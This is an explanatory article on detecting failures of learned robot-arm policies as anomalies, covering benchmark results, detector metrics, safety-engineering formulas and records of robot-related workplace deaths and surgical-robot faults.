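# Failure Detection in Robot Manipulation as Anomaly Detection, and Why Missed Failures Endanger People

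## How learned robot arms work and how they fail

Failure detection in robot manipulation means noticing, while a robot arm is still working, that its attempt at a task has gone wrong. Manipulation means handling objects, for example by grasping, carrying, folding or assembling them. Factory arms have done this for decades by repeating programmed movements in places where every part has a fixed position. Over the past few years, researchers have increasingly replaced the program with a neural network trained on examples, so that an arm can cope with a towel or a cup whose position nobody measured beforehand.

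Roboticists call such a network a policy. It takes in the robot's sensor readings and outputs the robot's next movements. A rollout is one attempt at a task, from start to finish. Policies fail often enough, and in enough different ways, that researchers build separate programs to monitor them. Many of these programs treat a failure as an anomaly, meaning a departure from what successful rollouts look like.

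### Learning from demonstrations

Most manipulation policies learn by imitation. A person steers the arm through the task several times while a computer records, at each moment, the camera images, the arm's position and the movement the person made next. Training then adjusts a neural network until the movements it outputs resemble the person's. The number of demonstrations can be small. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) found that a large published policy never succeeded on their robot without further training, so they trained it on 20 more demonstrations of picking and placing.

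*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the demonstrations used in imitation learning are naturally successes, and that the method defines no reward, a number that would measure how well the task is going. Because training never checks whether the robot completed the task, the finished policy gives no signal of whether it did.

People also do the same job in different ways. If half the demonstrators steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, a network that averages their movements steers into the obstacle. Generative policies avoid this by producing one plausible movement at random from the whole range. A diffusion policy learns to remove random noise added to demonstrated movements. In use, it starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps until a movement remains. A flow-matching policy learns a more direct route.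 Its training draws a straight line between a noise sample *z* and a demonstrated movement *a*, given by (1 − *s*)·*z* + *s*·*a*, with *s* running from 0 to 1. The network learns the direction along that line, *a* − *z*, and in use it follows the learned direction from fresh noise to a movement, which takes fewer steps than diffusion. Xu and colleagues ran their diffusion policies on only an eighth as many simulated rollouts as their flow-matching policies because diffusion was much slower. Because both kinds of policy choose movements at random, either can produce a bad movement in an ordinary scene.

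The largest policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs, which take camera images and a written instruction ("put the bowl on the plate") and output movements. Developers usually build them from models trained on images and text from the internet. OpenVLA and π0 are well-known examples. In the Stanford dissertation *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) judges that VLAs cover only a small fraction of the behaviour that general use would require and are much less reliable than humans.

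### One cycle of a pick-and-place task

In a simulated task called Square, an arm must pick up a square nut and put it on a peg. In the version that Xu and colleagues used, each cycle begins with camera images. An image network condenses them, and the result and the arm's position readings together form a list of 274 numbers. The policy then turns noise into a list of 160 numbers that describes the next *H* movements. Movements produced together like this are called an action chunk. The arm carries out the first *H′* movements, drops the rest, and repeats the cycle with new images until the nut is on the peg or time runs out.

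The arm moves on old information between one set of images and the next. If the nut slips just after the cameras record it in the gripper, the arm finishes its movement with an empty gripper. Executing less of each chunk before taking new images is evidently not enough to fix this if the policy uses them poorly. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a simulated benchmark, disturbed rollouts midway, for instance by moving the target object, and varied how much of each chunk five policies executed. Average success was 21.6% with the whole chunk, 24.1% with half of it and 19.2% with an eighth.

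In the same benchmark, policies still carried out the original grasp when the experimenters removed the target object. When they replaced the instruction with meaningless tokens, the arm followed nearly the same path. The experimenters caution that these results do not prove that the policies memorised their training runs. Whatever the cause, an arm that closes smoothly on empty air gives a detector little sign in its movement that anything is wrong.

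### The many ways to fail

On Square, the flow-matching policy of Xu and colleagues succeeded in 90% of 1,000 rollouts. The researchers show six different failures of a single trained policy on this task. The arm never picked up the nut, the nut slipped out of the gripper early or late, or it landed on the peg tilted upward, tilted downward or slightly askew. The failures also happened at different moments. Someone listing the failures in advance would need six entries for this task alone and could not be sure the list was complete.

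Researchers therefore sort failures by broader features. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) divide them by how the policy behaves over time. In an erratic failure, successive action chunks contradict each other. For example, one goes left around an obstacle and the next goes right, so the arm jitters between them or hits something. In a task-progression failure, the chunks agree with each other but the task does not advance, because the arm stalls, drifts away or sets the object down in the wrong place. A detector must catch erratic motion fast because it can knock things over within moments. The researchers say a stalled arm needs no immediate intervention, but that depends on what the arm is holding and who is standing near it. They also say that the two categories may not be exhaustive.

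Failures can also be divided into execution failures and planning failures. In an execution failure, the robot attempts the right action but fails to carry it out physically. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from simulation, in which arms had to put a mug in a microwave and close the door. When the rubber pads on the gripper were a quarter larger than normal, the arms still grasped the mug but dropped it on the way, and no model succeeded in more than 2 of 22 attempts. In a planning failure, the robot may perform every movement correctly but choose the wrong steps or the wrong order, as when an arm sets a box down in front of the drawer it has to open next. Agia notes that behaviours that work reliably one at a time often fail in sequence, because an early step can make a later one impossible. The robot's movements tend to look calm during planning failures,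 so most of these are failures to make progress.

Many rollouts go well for a while before they fail. In the benchmark *X2Real* (2026), a policy called DreamZero completed 4.85% of its tasks under familiar conditions, but its progress score, which counts partial completion, was 34.21. A detector has to find the point where such a rollout stops resembling a successful one.

### How little it takes

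These failures can occur when nothing about the scene has changed, but they are far more common when something has. Xu and colleagues simulated a bumped camera in three further tasks by raising one camera 10 cm partway through each rollout. In Transport, two arms move a hammer from a container to a bin on another shelf. In Can, one arm moves a drinks can into a smaller bin. In Toolhang, an arm assembles a frame from several parts.

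| Task | Flow-matching policy, normal camera | Flow-matching policy, raised camera | Diffusion policy, normal camera | Diffusion policy, raised camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Can | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Toolhang | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.54 |

The flow-matching policy's failure rate rose from 2% to 16% on Can and more than doubled on Transport and Toolhang. The diffusion policy's performance declined less on the first two tasks, but it had far fewer rollouts, and its three-point drop in success rate on Can could be chance.

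Newer and larger policies still have this problem. Cui and colleagues tested eight recent models on standard simulated tasks and changed only the robot's own set-up. Moving the main camera 20 degrees around the workspace, and somewhat nearer or farther, cut the average success rate from 0.932 to 0.448. Objects leaving the camera's view do not explain the drop. Under a larger camera move, one model's success rate fell to 0.23 on one group of tasks, even though the necessary objects were visible in every episode.

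Some changes do much less damage than others. Six models in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) largely withstood changes in lighting, but their success rate averaged 58.26% when the camera viewpoint changed. The paper's explanation is that moving the camera alters the relation between where an object appears in the image and where the arm must go to reach it. Changes can also compound. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, five policies each succeeded about 70% of the time or more when the experimenters changed either an object's colour or the fit between object and container, but none exceeded 13% when they changed both.

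Better design can remove much of the sensitivity to camera position. In *VersaCamVLA* (2026), a VLA designed for varying camera arrangements lost 0.81 percentage points at unfamiliar camera positions, while the established model π0.5 lost 16. In *M-WAM* (2026), the new model lost 6.64 points when the cameras were raised by 5 cm, while its rivals lost between 39 and 57. However, the experimenters recomputed the depth calibration after moving the cameras, and a robot would not have that correction right after someone bumped its camera.

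Nearly all these numbers come from simulation, but the tests on real robots show the same pattern. Xu and colleagues had two arms fold a red towel, and the policy succeeded in 96% of 50 rollouts. Success fell to 58% when the towel started out crumpled with an unfamiliar blue spatula beside it. In their other task, the arms had to set a fallen cup upright and wipe up the spill. A diffusion policy's success rate fell from 82% to 52% when a green towel replaced the usual white or grey one. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports a task with a headphone stand, viewed from camera positions absent from training. A policy trained on several views succeeded in 5 of 30 attempts, and the improved version in 14.

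### Scoring a detector

During a rollout, a failure detector computes a score that rises as the rollout looks less normal, and it raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Each rollout has one of four outcomes. The table uses invented counts, with 20 failures in 200 rollouts.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 20 failed rollouts | 15 caught (true positives) | 5 missed failures (false negatives) |
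| 180 successful rollouts | 18 false alarms (false positives) | 162 left alone (true negatives) |

The detector catches 15 of 20 failures, a true positive rate of 0.75, and raises no alarm on 162 of 180 successes, a true negative rate of 0.90. Its plain accuracy, the share of all rollouts judged correctly, is 177 out of 200, or 88.5%. A detector that never raised an alarm would score higher, at 90%, because most rollouts succeed. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the two rates. The working detector gets (0.75 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.825, and the one that never raises an alarm gets (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5, the same as guessing. Balanced accuracy does not show how many of the alarms reaching the person on duty are false, which in this example is 18 of 33.

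Unlike these figures, AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on where the threshold is set. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher score than a randomly chosen success. Suppose two failures score 0.9 and 0.4, and three successes score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The failure has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. It is also the area under a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves through its whole range. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means chance. Published AUROC values do not always follow this scale. Rajaprakash and colleagues build their curve from a limited set of threshold settings, and in their results a detector that always predicts failure scores 0, where the standard definition gives 0.5.

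None of these measures includes time. Failure onset is the moment the rollout goes wrong, and detection delay is the time from onset to alarm. If the nut slips six seconds into the rollout and the alarm comes at eight, the delay is two seconds. Many experiments don't report this delay. Xu and colleagues measure detection time from the start of the rollout, which would give eight seconds here and doesn't show how long the arm kept moving after the slip. Agia counts a failure as caught if the alarm comes at any point in a rollout that fails, so a detector can have a perfect true positive rate even if every alarm comes after the nut has hit the floor.

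## How an undetected failure comes to endanger people

Suppose a home robot has to carry a mug of hot tea from the kitchen counter to a side table next to someone in an armchair, then fetch milk and pour some in. Halfway across the room, the mug starts slipping through the gripper's fingers. If the arm stopped over empty floor, the worst result would probably be a broken mug and a puddle. If no program detects the slip, the robot keeps carrying the mug towards the person. Researchers have measured some of the possible consequences but have only argued for the others.

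Slips like this are common. *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) describes grasping errors as the more frequent of two typical failures in real-robot tests of a VLA, and in its example the object slides out after an unstable grasp. Some robots could detect such a slip by touch, but the reading helps only if software changes the robot's movement in response. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, reports that the hands of NEO, a humanoid home robot, have touch sensors and force control, but that the hardware still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

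### The arm carries on

Learned policies don't reliably check whether the last movement worked. In *LIBERO-RECOVER*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran six models on simulated household tasks and collected 2,178 situations in which a model had failed without interference from the experimenters. In one, the arm misses a black bowl and then moves its empty gripper along the usual route to the plate. In another, the instruction is to open a drawer, but the arm never properly engages with it and makes a placing movement near a plate instead. The grasps at missing objects in LIBERO-Pro2.0, which *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) also reports, follow the same pattern.

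Part of the explanation is that the arm cannot react to new images in the middle of an action chunk. The models in LIBERO-RECOVER normally executed eight movements per chunk at 20 movements a second, so they ran for 0.4 seconds on old images. A 32-movement chunk would last 1.6 seconds. Liu and colleagues found that the models recovered from failures steadily less often as the executed chunk grew from 4 movements to 32. LIBERO-Pro2.0 found no such steady trend, so shorter chunks are not a reliable fix. Old images also can't be the whole explanation, because a trip to the plate takes longer than 0.4 seconds. The policy must have received new images of an empty gripper on the way and still produced the same movements.

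The arm carrying the mug therefore keeps its normal speed and route while the tea tilts. This link has the strongest evidence of any between a slip and an injury, though most of that evidence comes from simulation.

### Small errors that grow

The mug now hangs at an angle that no demonstration included. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution (OOD) because they differ from the model's training data. In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) argue that learned models may behave unreliably on OOD inputs, and that what matters is the effect on the whole robot over time. One of their two running examples is a household arm with a single policy that turns sensor readings directly into movements, so a bad output reaches the motors without passing through a separate planning module. The paper sets out a research agenda and reports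 no experiments on such an arm.

The mathematics of imitation learning gives a reason to expect trouble. Let *e* be the distance between where the arm is and where a skilled demonstrator would have had it. At each step the policy adds a fresh error ε, and its reaction to already being off course multiplies the old error by some factor *a*. A simple model of this is

*e*(next) = *a* · *e*(now) + ε.

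Starting from zero, the error after *T* steps is ε · (*a*^*T* − 1) / (*a* − 1). In an invented case, ε = 1 mm and the arm moves for one second at 20 steps a second. If *a* = 0.9, the arm ends up about 9 mm off and will never be more than 10 mm off. If *a* = 1.1, it ends up 57 mm off, which is more than enough to miss a side table's edge, and the error keeps growing exponentially.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that exponential growth of this kind can occur even when the robot's mechanics are stable and the demonstrator's own corrections would have damped the errors. A given robot may do better. The paper also shows that copying demonstrations avoids the problem if they are spread widely enough around the ideal path, and it gives evidence that more sophisticated policies reduce it. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential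 Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) reports that both action chunks and more varied data limit the growth. Designers therefore face a tradeoff with action chunks, which steady the arm but also make it move on old images.

The measurements fit the theory. Liu and colleagues divided each rollout into the phases before, during and after the failure and scored the models in each. The models' average performance fell from 15.0% before the failure to 6.7% after it on one group of tasks, and from 26.2% to 0.3% on the largest group. They attribute the drop to repeated unsuccessful attempts pushing the robot into less and less familiar situations.

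It is less clear that the movements become unpredictable. Some do, as in the erratic failures that Agia, Sinha and colleagues describe, where one action chunk contradicts the next. But the empty gripper on its way to the plate moved exactly as it would have with a bowl in it. Santhanam, Mitrevski and colleagues (2025) state in *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* that using policies that cannot recognise failures may lead to unsafe behaviour. Their experiments, on reaching for a door handle and putting an object in a bowl, measured how often the robot completed the task. Nobody was at risk in these experiments, so they don't show that an unreliable robot is also unsafe.

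### From the gripper to the person

The experiment that comes closest to testing that step used sensor faults in place of policy failures. Ma, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *A Time-series Data Generation Tool for Risk Assessment of Robotic Applications*, simulated a robot arm welding or drilling a workpiece while two human hands rested nearby. During each run they falsified the position reading of one joint, adding a constant offset in half the runs and random noise in the other half. They counted a safety violation whenever the tool came within 20 cm of the centre of a hand.

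With an offset, 2,494 samples recorded over 100 runs were violations, but with noise none were. The offset often made the arm accelerate unexpectedly, and in one run the arm crashed. The noise usually left the motion planner unable to compute a path, so the arm waited or skipped a drilling step. Even with an offset, the danger came some time after the fault, and many faults led to no danger. The arm followed a conventional motion planner, not a learned policy, but the contrast between offset and noise is useful for thinking about the mug. A steady false reading is dangerous because the robot can keep acting on it without interruption, much as a policy can carry on as if a failed grasp had worked.

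Even a collision may not injure anyone. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025), a survey, explains that a separate control layer beneath the learned policy usually limits contact force. If that layer works, a robot whose policy is failing can bump into a person without pressing hard. But limiting force doesn't prevent burns, and an arm that stays within every force limit can still pour hot tea into someone's lap.

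Evidence about spills is thin. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checked simulated rollouts of 24 policies against eight kinds of safety rule, using a tilt of more than 15 degrees during transport as a stand-in for a spill. It did not simulate people or measure actual spills, so the step from a tilted mug to a scalded person is inferred from everyday physics. A maker can also prevent such scalds by keeping the robot away from hot drinks. According to *From AI Slop to Robotics Slop*, an article in the newsletter Artificial Corner, NEO's safety systems stop it from picking up anything heavy, hot or sharp. The product page of its maker, 1X, lists a soft body and joints that cannot pinch but does not mention this restriction.

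### Later steps start from the wrong place

If the mug drops and nobody is hurt, the robot still has to fetch the milk and may pour it where the mug should be. Liu and colleagues sorted their failure situations by how much a robot must correct before it can continue. The table illustrates each level with the mug example and gives the success rates of π0, one of the six models, on two groups of tasks.

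| What recovery requires | Equivalent for the mug | π0, LIBERO-Goal | π0, LIBERO-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the movement | The gripper missed, and the mug stands where it was | 50.6% | 39.4% |
| Adapt the movement | The mug has shifted but is still usable | 21.9% | 20.6% |
| Restore the object | The mug lies on its side | 5.9% | 10.1% |
| Clear the surroundings | Something the arm knocked over is in the way | 2.7% | 0.0% |

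None of the six models completed any scenario of the hardest kind in LIBERO-100. Models that could not recover also tended to repeat the failed action, often with progressively worse consequences. For example, a robot that keeps grasping at a tipped-over mug can push it off the table.

Teaching robots to recover from failures has helped only a little so far. Four people steered the robot through 3,184 recoveries. Adding these to the training data raised one model's success rate on the LIBERO-100 failures from 19.3% to 23.6%, and another's from 13.3% to 20.6%. Both models still failed to recover more than three-quarters of the time, so policies like these need a detector or a person to stop them.

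### What people nearby assume

The person in the armchair could step in, but they could also be reading, hear the robot set something down, and reach for the mug without looking. How much people rely on a robot that has failed depends heavily on whether the failure is visible.

Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, showed 326 people videos of a robot arm meant to put a disposable water bottle in the bin. Before and after the first video, each participant bet $2 on either the robot or a coin toss and rated their confidence, which gave a score from −5 to +5. When the gripper stayed closed and pushed the bottle, the score fell by 3.40 on average. When the arm froze for 15 seconds, it fell by 2.46. When the arm smoothly picked up a reusable thermos and threw it away instead, the score rose by 0.19, and 42% of viewers said the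 robot had done its job. The overall difference between failure types fell just short of the researchers' threshold for strong evidence, so the exact ranking is uncertain. After two more videos in which the robot succeeded, 95% of participants bet on it with at least moderate confidence, whatever they had seen first.

People notice a failure in front of them, and they mind when the robot doesn't acknowledge it. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 people solve puzzles with a robot arm that failed on purpose. In one type of failure, the gripper didn't close fully, and the arm moved as if to place a piece it had never picked up. The robot either said nothing, said that something might have gone wrong, or named the error and, for grasping and planning failures, corrected it. Participants rated the robot lower on trust and intelligence when it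 said nothing than when it gave either announcement, particularly after grasping and planning failures. So people don't always over-trust robots. The result is also encouraging for anomaly detection, because a detector that can only report that something looks wrong provides enough information for the vaguer announcement.

By contrast, *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* describes an older experiment in which all 26 participants followed a guide robot during a staged emergency with artificial smoke and fire alarms. Half had watched it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. In follow-up trials, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, people stopped following the robot only when it made errors during the emergency itself, and some continued even then. Other possible explanations listed in the article are that participants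 may have guessed the fire was fake or followed out of politeness, and that many were young students.

The robot in that experiment was a moving guide, and none of the three studies measured whether people put their hands or bodies closer to an arm after missing a failure. The claim that silent failures draw people into danger is therefore plausible but untested. The video study supports the narrower claim that a smooth failure is easy to mistake for a success and that later successes quickly restore people's confidence. The person in the chair will look up if a mug slips noisily to the floor, but probably not if a loosely held mug arrives on time.

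### Unhelpful failures and harmful successes

Most failures are only a nuisance. If a robot fails to lift a mug, someone goes without a drink. But a robot that stalls while holding a full mug over a person's legs is dangerous.

A robot can also harm someone while succeeding at its task. It may deliver the tea as instructed but drip some on the person's arm. Fan and colleagues found that the robot broke at least one safety rule in 58% of failed rollouts and 22% of successful ones. Their success rates and rollout counts imply roughly the following split of 18,000 simulated rollouts.

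| | No safety rule broken | At least one rule broken |
|---|---|---|
| Task succeeded | 65% | 18% |
| Task failed | 7% | 10% |

About two thirds of the rollouts that broke a rule were successes, because successes far outnumbered failures. A perfect failure detector would have raised no alarm on those successful rollouts. Failed rollouts broke rules at a higher rate, but that doesn't prove that failing caused the violations, because the harder kitchen tasks produced both more failures and more broken rules.

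The figures overstate the danger to people because the rules are strict. Moving a neighbouring object by more than 5 mm counts as a violation. On one task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful rollout of every policy broke a rule, which may mean the rule doesn't suit the task. But unsafe successes also occur outside simulation. In a small test on a real arm, the researchers labelled 4 of 26 successful rollouts unsafe from video.

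### Counting the dangerous failures that nobody detects

Safety engineers dealt with silent failures long before robots learned from demonstrations. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic control systems, separates dangerous failures from safe ones and detected failures from undetected ones. Suppose a relay cuts the power when someone presses an emergency stop. If the relay sticks open, the machine halts, which is safe. If its contacts weld shut, the emergency stop no longer works, and the failure stays undetected until someone presses the button or an automatic self-test finds it.

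The standard calls the share of dangerous failures that such tests detect the diagnostic coverage. It leads to a simple formula:

undetected dangerous failure rate = (1 − diagnostic coverage) × dangerous failure rate.

For a robot arm, the failure detector takes the place of the self-test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a household robot does 100 tasks a day and fails at 5% of them, or 5 a day. If 2% of those failures could hurt someone, that is 0.1 a day, or 36.5 a year. A detector that catches 75% of these dangerous failures would miss about 9 a year. Most of the missed failures would injure no one because nobody happened to be in the way, but a thousand such households would have about 9,000 of them a year.

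Even a highly reliable robot can fail often if it acts often. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, point out that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes a day. They also cite a projection that about 82,000 humanoid robots will ship in 2026, up from roughly 2,500 in 2024.

The 75% in the example has to be the share of *dangerous* failures caught, but experiments usually report only the share of all failures caught. Because only 2% of failures here are dangerous, that overall share depends very little on how many of them the detector catches. A detector could miss every dangerous failure, catch 76.5% of the harmless ones and still catch 75% overall. It would then miss 36.5 dangerous failures a year instead of 9.

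A deeper objection to borrowing the formula is that engineers developed it for random hardware faults, whereas a policy's errors are systematic. Relays wear out at scattered times, so a large batch has a fairly steady failure rate, and one relay's failure usually reveals little about when the next will fail. But if a robot grips a certain glazed mug too high, it will tend to do so every morning, and so will every other robot that runs the same policy. Generative policies add some randomness to each attempt, but the odds of an error still depend on the scene, as the simulations with a raised camera by Xu and colleagues showed. IEC 61508 deals with systematic errors mainly through requirements on how engineers design and check a system, rather than through failure rates.

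ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken. A driver-assistance camera may work as built and still fail to detect a pedestrian against low sun. Under the standard, engineers should search for the conditions that trigger such failures, reduce the risk from those they find, and reduce the number of unknown hazardous situations. For the tea-carrying robot, triggering conditions might include a wet mug, a shiny glaze or a camera that someone knocked while dusting.

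Engineers can meet this objection by applying the formula to each condition separately. Suppose 90 of the robot's 100 daily tasks are in familiar conditions, where 2% fail and the detector catches 90% of failures. The other 10 are in unfamiliar conditions, where 32% fail and the detector catches two thirds of failures. The totals are the same as before, with 5 failures a day and about 9 missed dangerous ones a year. Now the family moves house, and half the tasks become unfamiliar. Neither the robot nor the detector has changed, but failures rise to 17 a day and missed dangerous ones to about 40 a year. A single figure for diagnostic coverage holds only for the mix of conditions in which engineers measured it, and it leaves out any condition they didn't think to include.

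### How much time a detector has

An alarm that comes after the tea has landed prevents nothing. Counting from failure onset, a detector is useful only if

detection time + reaction time + stopping time < time until harm.

Detection time includes the wait until the failure shows in the sensor readings and the time the computer needs to calculate a score. Reaction time runs from the alarm to the moment the brakes or motors begin to act. The arm keeps moving during both, and the distance it covers is its speed multiplied by the total time. Detectors take between about 0.04 and 1.45 seconds to calculate a score. At 0.5 metres per second, the arm travels 2 cm in the shorter time and about 73 cm in the longer one, so a slower detector could mean that the arm stops over the person's lap instead of beside the armchair.

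If the arm brakes at a constant rate *b* from speed *v*, it travels a further *v*²/(2*b*) before stopping. With an invented reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a deceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared, reaction and braking add 5 cm each, so the total is 12 cm with the fast computation and about 83 cm with the slow one. These distances grow with speed. 1X gives NEO's walking speed as 1.4 metres per second, at which the robot covers two metres in 1.45 seconds. It also lists a hand speed of 8 metres per second, presumably a maximum, at which the hand travels 32 cm in 0.04 seconds.

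Stopping the arm helps only while the mug is still sliding through the gripper. Once dropped, an object falls 90 cm to the floor in 0.43 seconds, or 30 cm onto someone's lap in a quarter of a second. If the mug slides for two seconds before it falls, even the slow computation leaves about half a second to halt the arm before it reaches the person, but if the mug slips out in half a second, only the fast computation is quick enough to help.

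Foreseeing danger would give a detector more time, but general-purpose models are poor at it. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) tested three vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on 2,940 simulated episodes of people and robots sharing a home. The models had to recognise contact or warn of it in advance. The best score on either task was 56% Macro-F1, a measure that penalises both missed and false warnings and has a maximum of 100%.

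The time available to stop the arm depends on the kind of harm. Fan and colleagues measured how long each rule violation lasted. Excessive tilt typically lasted between 24 and 57 control steps, which is more than a second at 20 steps a second, so an alarm can come while a mug is still tilting and the arm can still stop. Excessive force typically lasted one step on the tabletop tasks and four on the kitchen tasks, at most a fifth of a second, and built up with little warning. Few detectors could stop an arm in that time, so protection against hard contact has to come from speed and force limits already in place when the arm touches someone.

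## What accident records show

Robots have killed and injured people by continuing a movement after something had gone wrong, but accident records rarely show that the cause was a task failure nobody had noticed. In most of the cases described in any detail, the robot was working as designed or people already knew about the fault, and the robot failed to detect a person within its reach.

### Deaths and injuries at work

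*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) counted 41 deaths in 26 years. Layne, a researcher at the US workplace-safety institute NIOSH, searched a national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then read each description to confirm that a robot was involved. Layne thinks the true number is higher, because some descriptions were too brief or used words other than the search terms.

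In 32 of the 41 cases, the robot struck the worker while moving under its own power, which is consistent with a robot that keeps running after a failure. But 24 descriptions mention maintenance. Of the 17 that name the kind of maintenance, 12 involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. People mostly do these tasks because somebody has already noticed a problem, so an alarm would have given those workers no new information.

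The same kind of accident still happens. *死亡災害発生状況(1月把握分)* (2026), a list of fatal accidents from Japan's Shizuoka Labour Bureau, includes one from June 2025. A temporary worker on a welding line leaned in to check the equipment, and a transfer robot trapped the worker against the frame that holds the parts. The worker died the following January.

In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders, Sener and Chen (2024) searched the severe injury reports that US employers must file after an amputation or a hospital admission, and found 77 robot accidents between 2015 and 2022. Stationary robots accounted for 54 accidents and 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso. Mobile robots accounted for the other 23 accidents and 27 injuries, mainly fractures to the legs and feet.

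*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,076 claims, which three reviewers identified from 2,399 candidates. About 85% of the claims involved no more than medical care and a week off work. Many had nothing to do with a robot's behaviour. A fifth were for overexertion, such as straining a back while lifting robot parts, and in 19% the robot was switched off.

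Yearly claims in Ohio fell by 51% over the period. US deaths stayed roughly level while yearly installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000, by Layne's figures, so each robot has probably become less dangerous. But Layne's cases mostly involved traditional industrial robots, so the trend is weak evidence about arms that choose their movements from camera images.

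### Faults in surgical robots

A much larger set of records on malfunctioning robots comes from operating theatres. Surgeons control these robots' movements from a console, but the robots have built-in fault detection. When a robot detects a fault it cannot correct, the surgical team must restart it or finish the operation without it.

*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) uses a text-analysis program to sort 10,624 reports made to the US Food and Drug Administration between 2000 and 2013. The people who filed the reports classified 144 of the events as deaths, 1,391 as injuries and 8,061 as malfunctions. Surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic operations in the same period. The robots did not necessarily cause the deaths. Of the 86 death reports the researchers read by hand, half listed the inherent risks of surgery as the cause and nearly a third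 gave no cause. Of 410 injury reports, 62% involved device malfunctions.

Two of the paper's categories allow a rough comparison between faults that the robot detected and instruments that did not operate as intended. The second category makes up 8.6% of all reports according to the abstract, but 10.1% according to the detailed counts.

| | System errors detected by the robot | Unintended instrument operation |
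|---|---|---|
| Reports | 536 | 1,078 |
| Team restarted the system | 43.1% | 2.9% |
| Team switched to non-robotic surgery | 61.6% | 8.6% |
| Team rescheduled the operation | 24.8% | 1.9% |
| Report classed as injury or death | 24 (4.5%) | 54 (5.0%) |

Detected faults interrupted surgery far more often than faults in the second category, but the share of reports involving injury or death was almost the same. Detection may still have prevented harm, because nobody knows what the detected faults would have done if the robot had continued. The categories also overlap, and the second includes instruments that failed to work as well as ones that moved without a command. A surgeon was watching in both groups, whereas a robot carrying tea will often be unsupervised.

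Stopping in the middle of a task can also do harm. In one heart or chest operation, an electronic component failed and the robot reported an unrecoverable error. The surgeon worked the camera by hand instead of switching to conventional surgery. The operation ran very long, the gas holding the body cavity open escaped, and the patient was injured. Alemzadeh and colleagues list poor training and troubleshooting among the contributing causes.

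Malfunctions found early caused much less disruption. Staff found 1,019 malfunctions before an operation began, and only 22 of these led them to reschedule or change technique. For a household robot, the equivalent would be an alarm before the gripper lifts the mug.

### What the machines did not detect

In January 1979, a parts-retrieval robot at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, struck and killed Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker. Accounts differ on why he was there. Judge Sullivan of the Michigan Court of Appeals wrote that Williams had entered the storage area to investigate a malfunction. According to IBTimes UK's *A One-Ton Ford Robot Crushed a Man*, the robot had produced conflicting inventory figures, and he went to check the stock by hand. According to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*, he was retrieving a part because the robot was too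 slow. Layne notes that the robot kept working and that 30 minutes passed before anyone found Williams.

In each of these accounts, Williams was in the robot's path because people had noticed that the system was working badly. With a better detector for inventory faults, he might only have gone in sooner. The robot needed a way to detect him. His family argued in court that it had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise, and a jury ordered the manufacturer to pay them $10 million. Detecting the collision would have stopped the robot, but probably too late, since the blow killed him instantly, according to the museum's account.

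According to Claims Journal (2019), a worker at a bottled-water plant in Washington State reached under the forks of a driverless forklift in 2015 to remove a strip of plastic that was interfering with its sensors. Layne writes that the forklift then reactivated and crushed the worker. Noticing the problem had led the worker directly into danger. The plastic had apparently been keeping the machine still. If so, the forklift had responded to the obstruction but could start again while someone was underneath.

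In November 2023, a robot stacking boxes of peppers in South Korea crushed a man to death against a conveyor belt. The Korea Times (2023) carried an early report that the robot had apparently identified him as a box, but a police official quoted in the Daily Herald's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* rejected that explanation. The man worked for a company that installs robots and had come to check the machine. Security video indicated that he had approached it with a box in his hands, which probably set it off. Police said the machine was simple and did not use AI, and they thought human error was a more likely cause than a defect.

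If the official was right, the sensors correctly detected a box. An anomaly detector that relied on the same sensors might have found nothing unusual. A detector that used a camera could have raised an alarm when a person stood beside the conveyor, unless people also stood there during ordinary runs.

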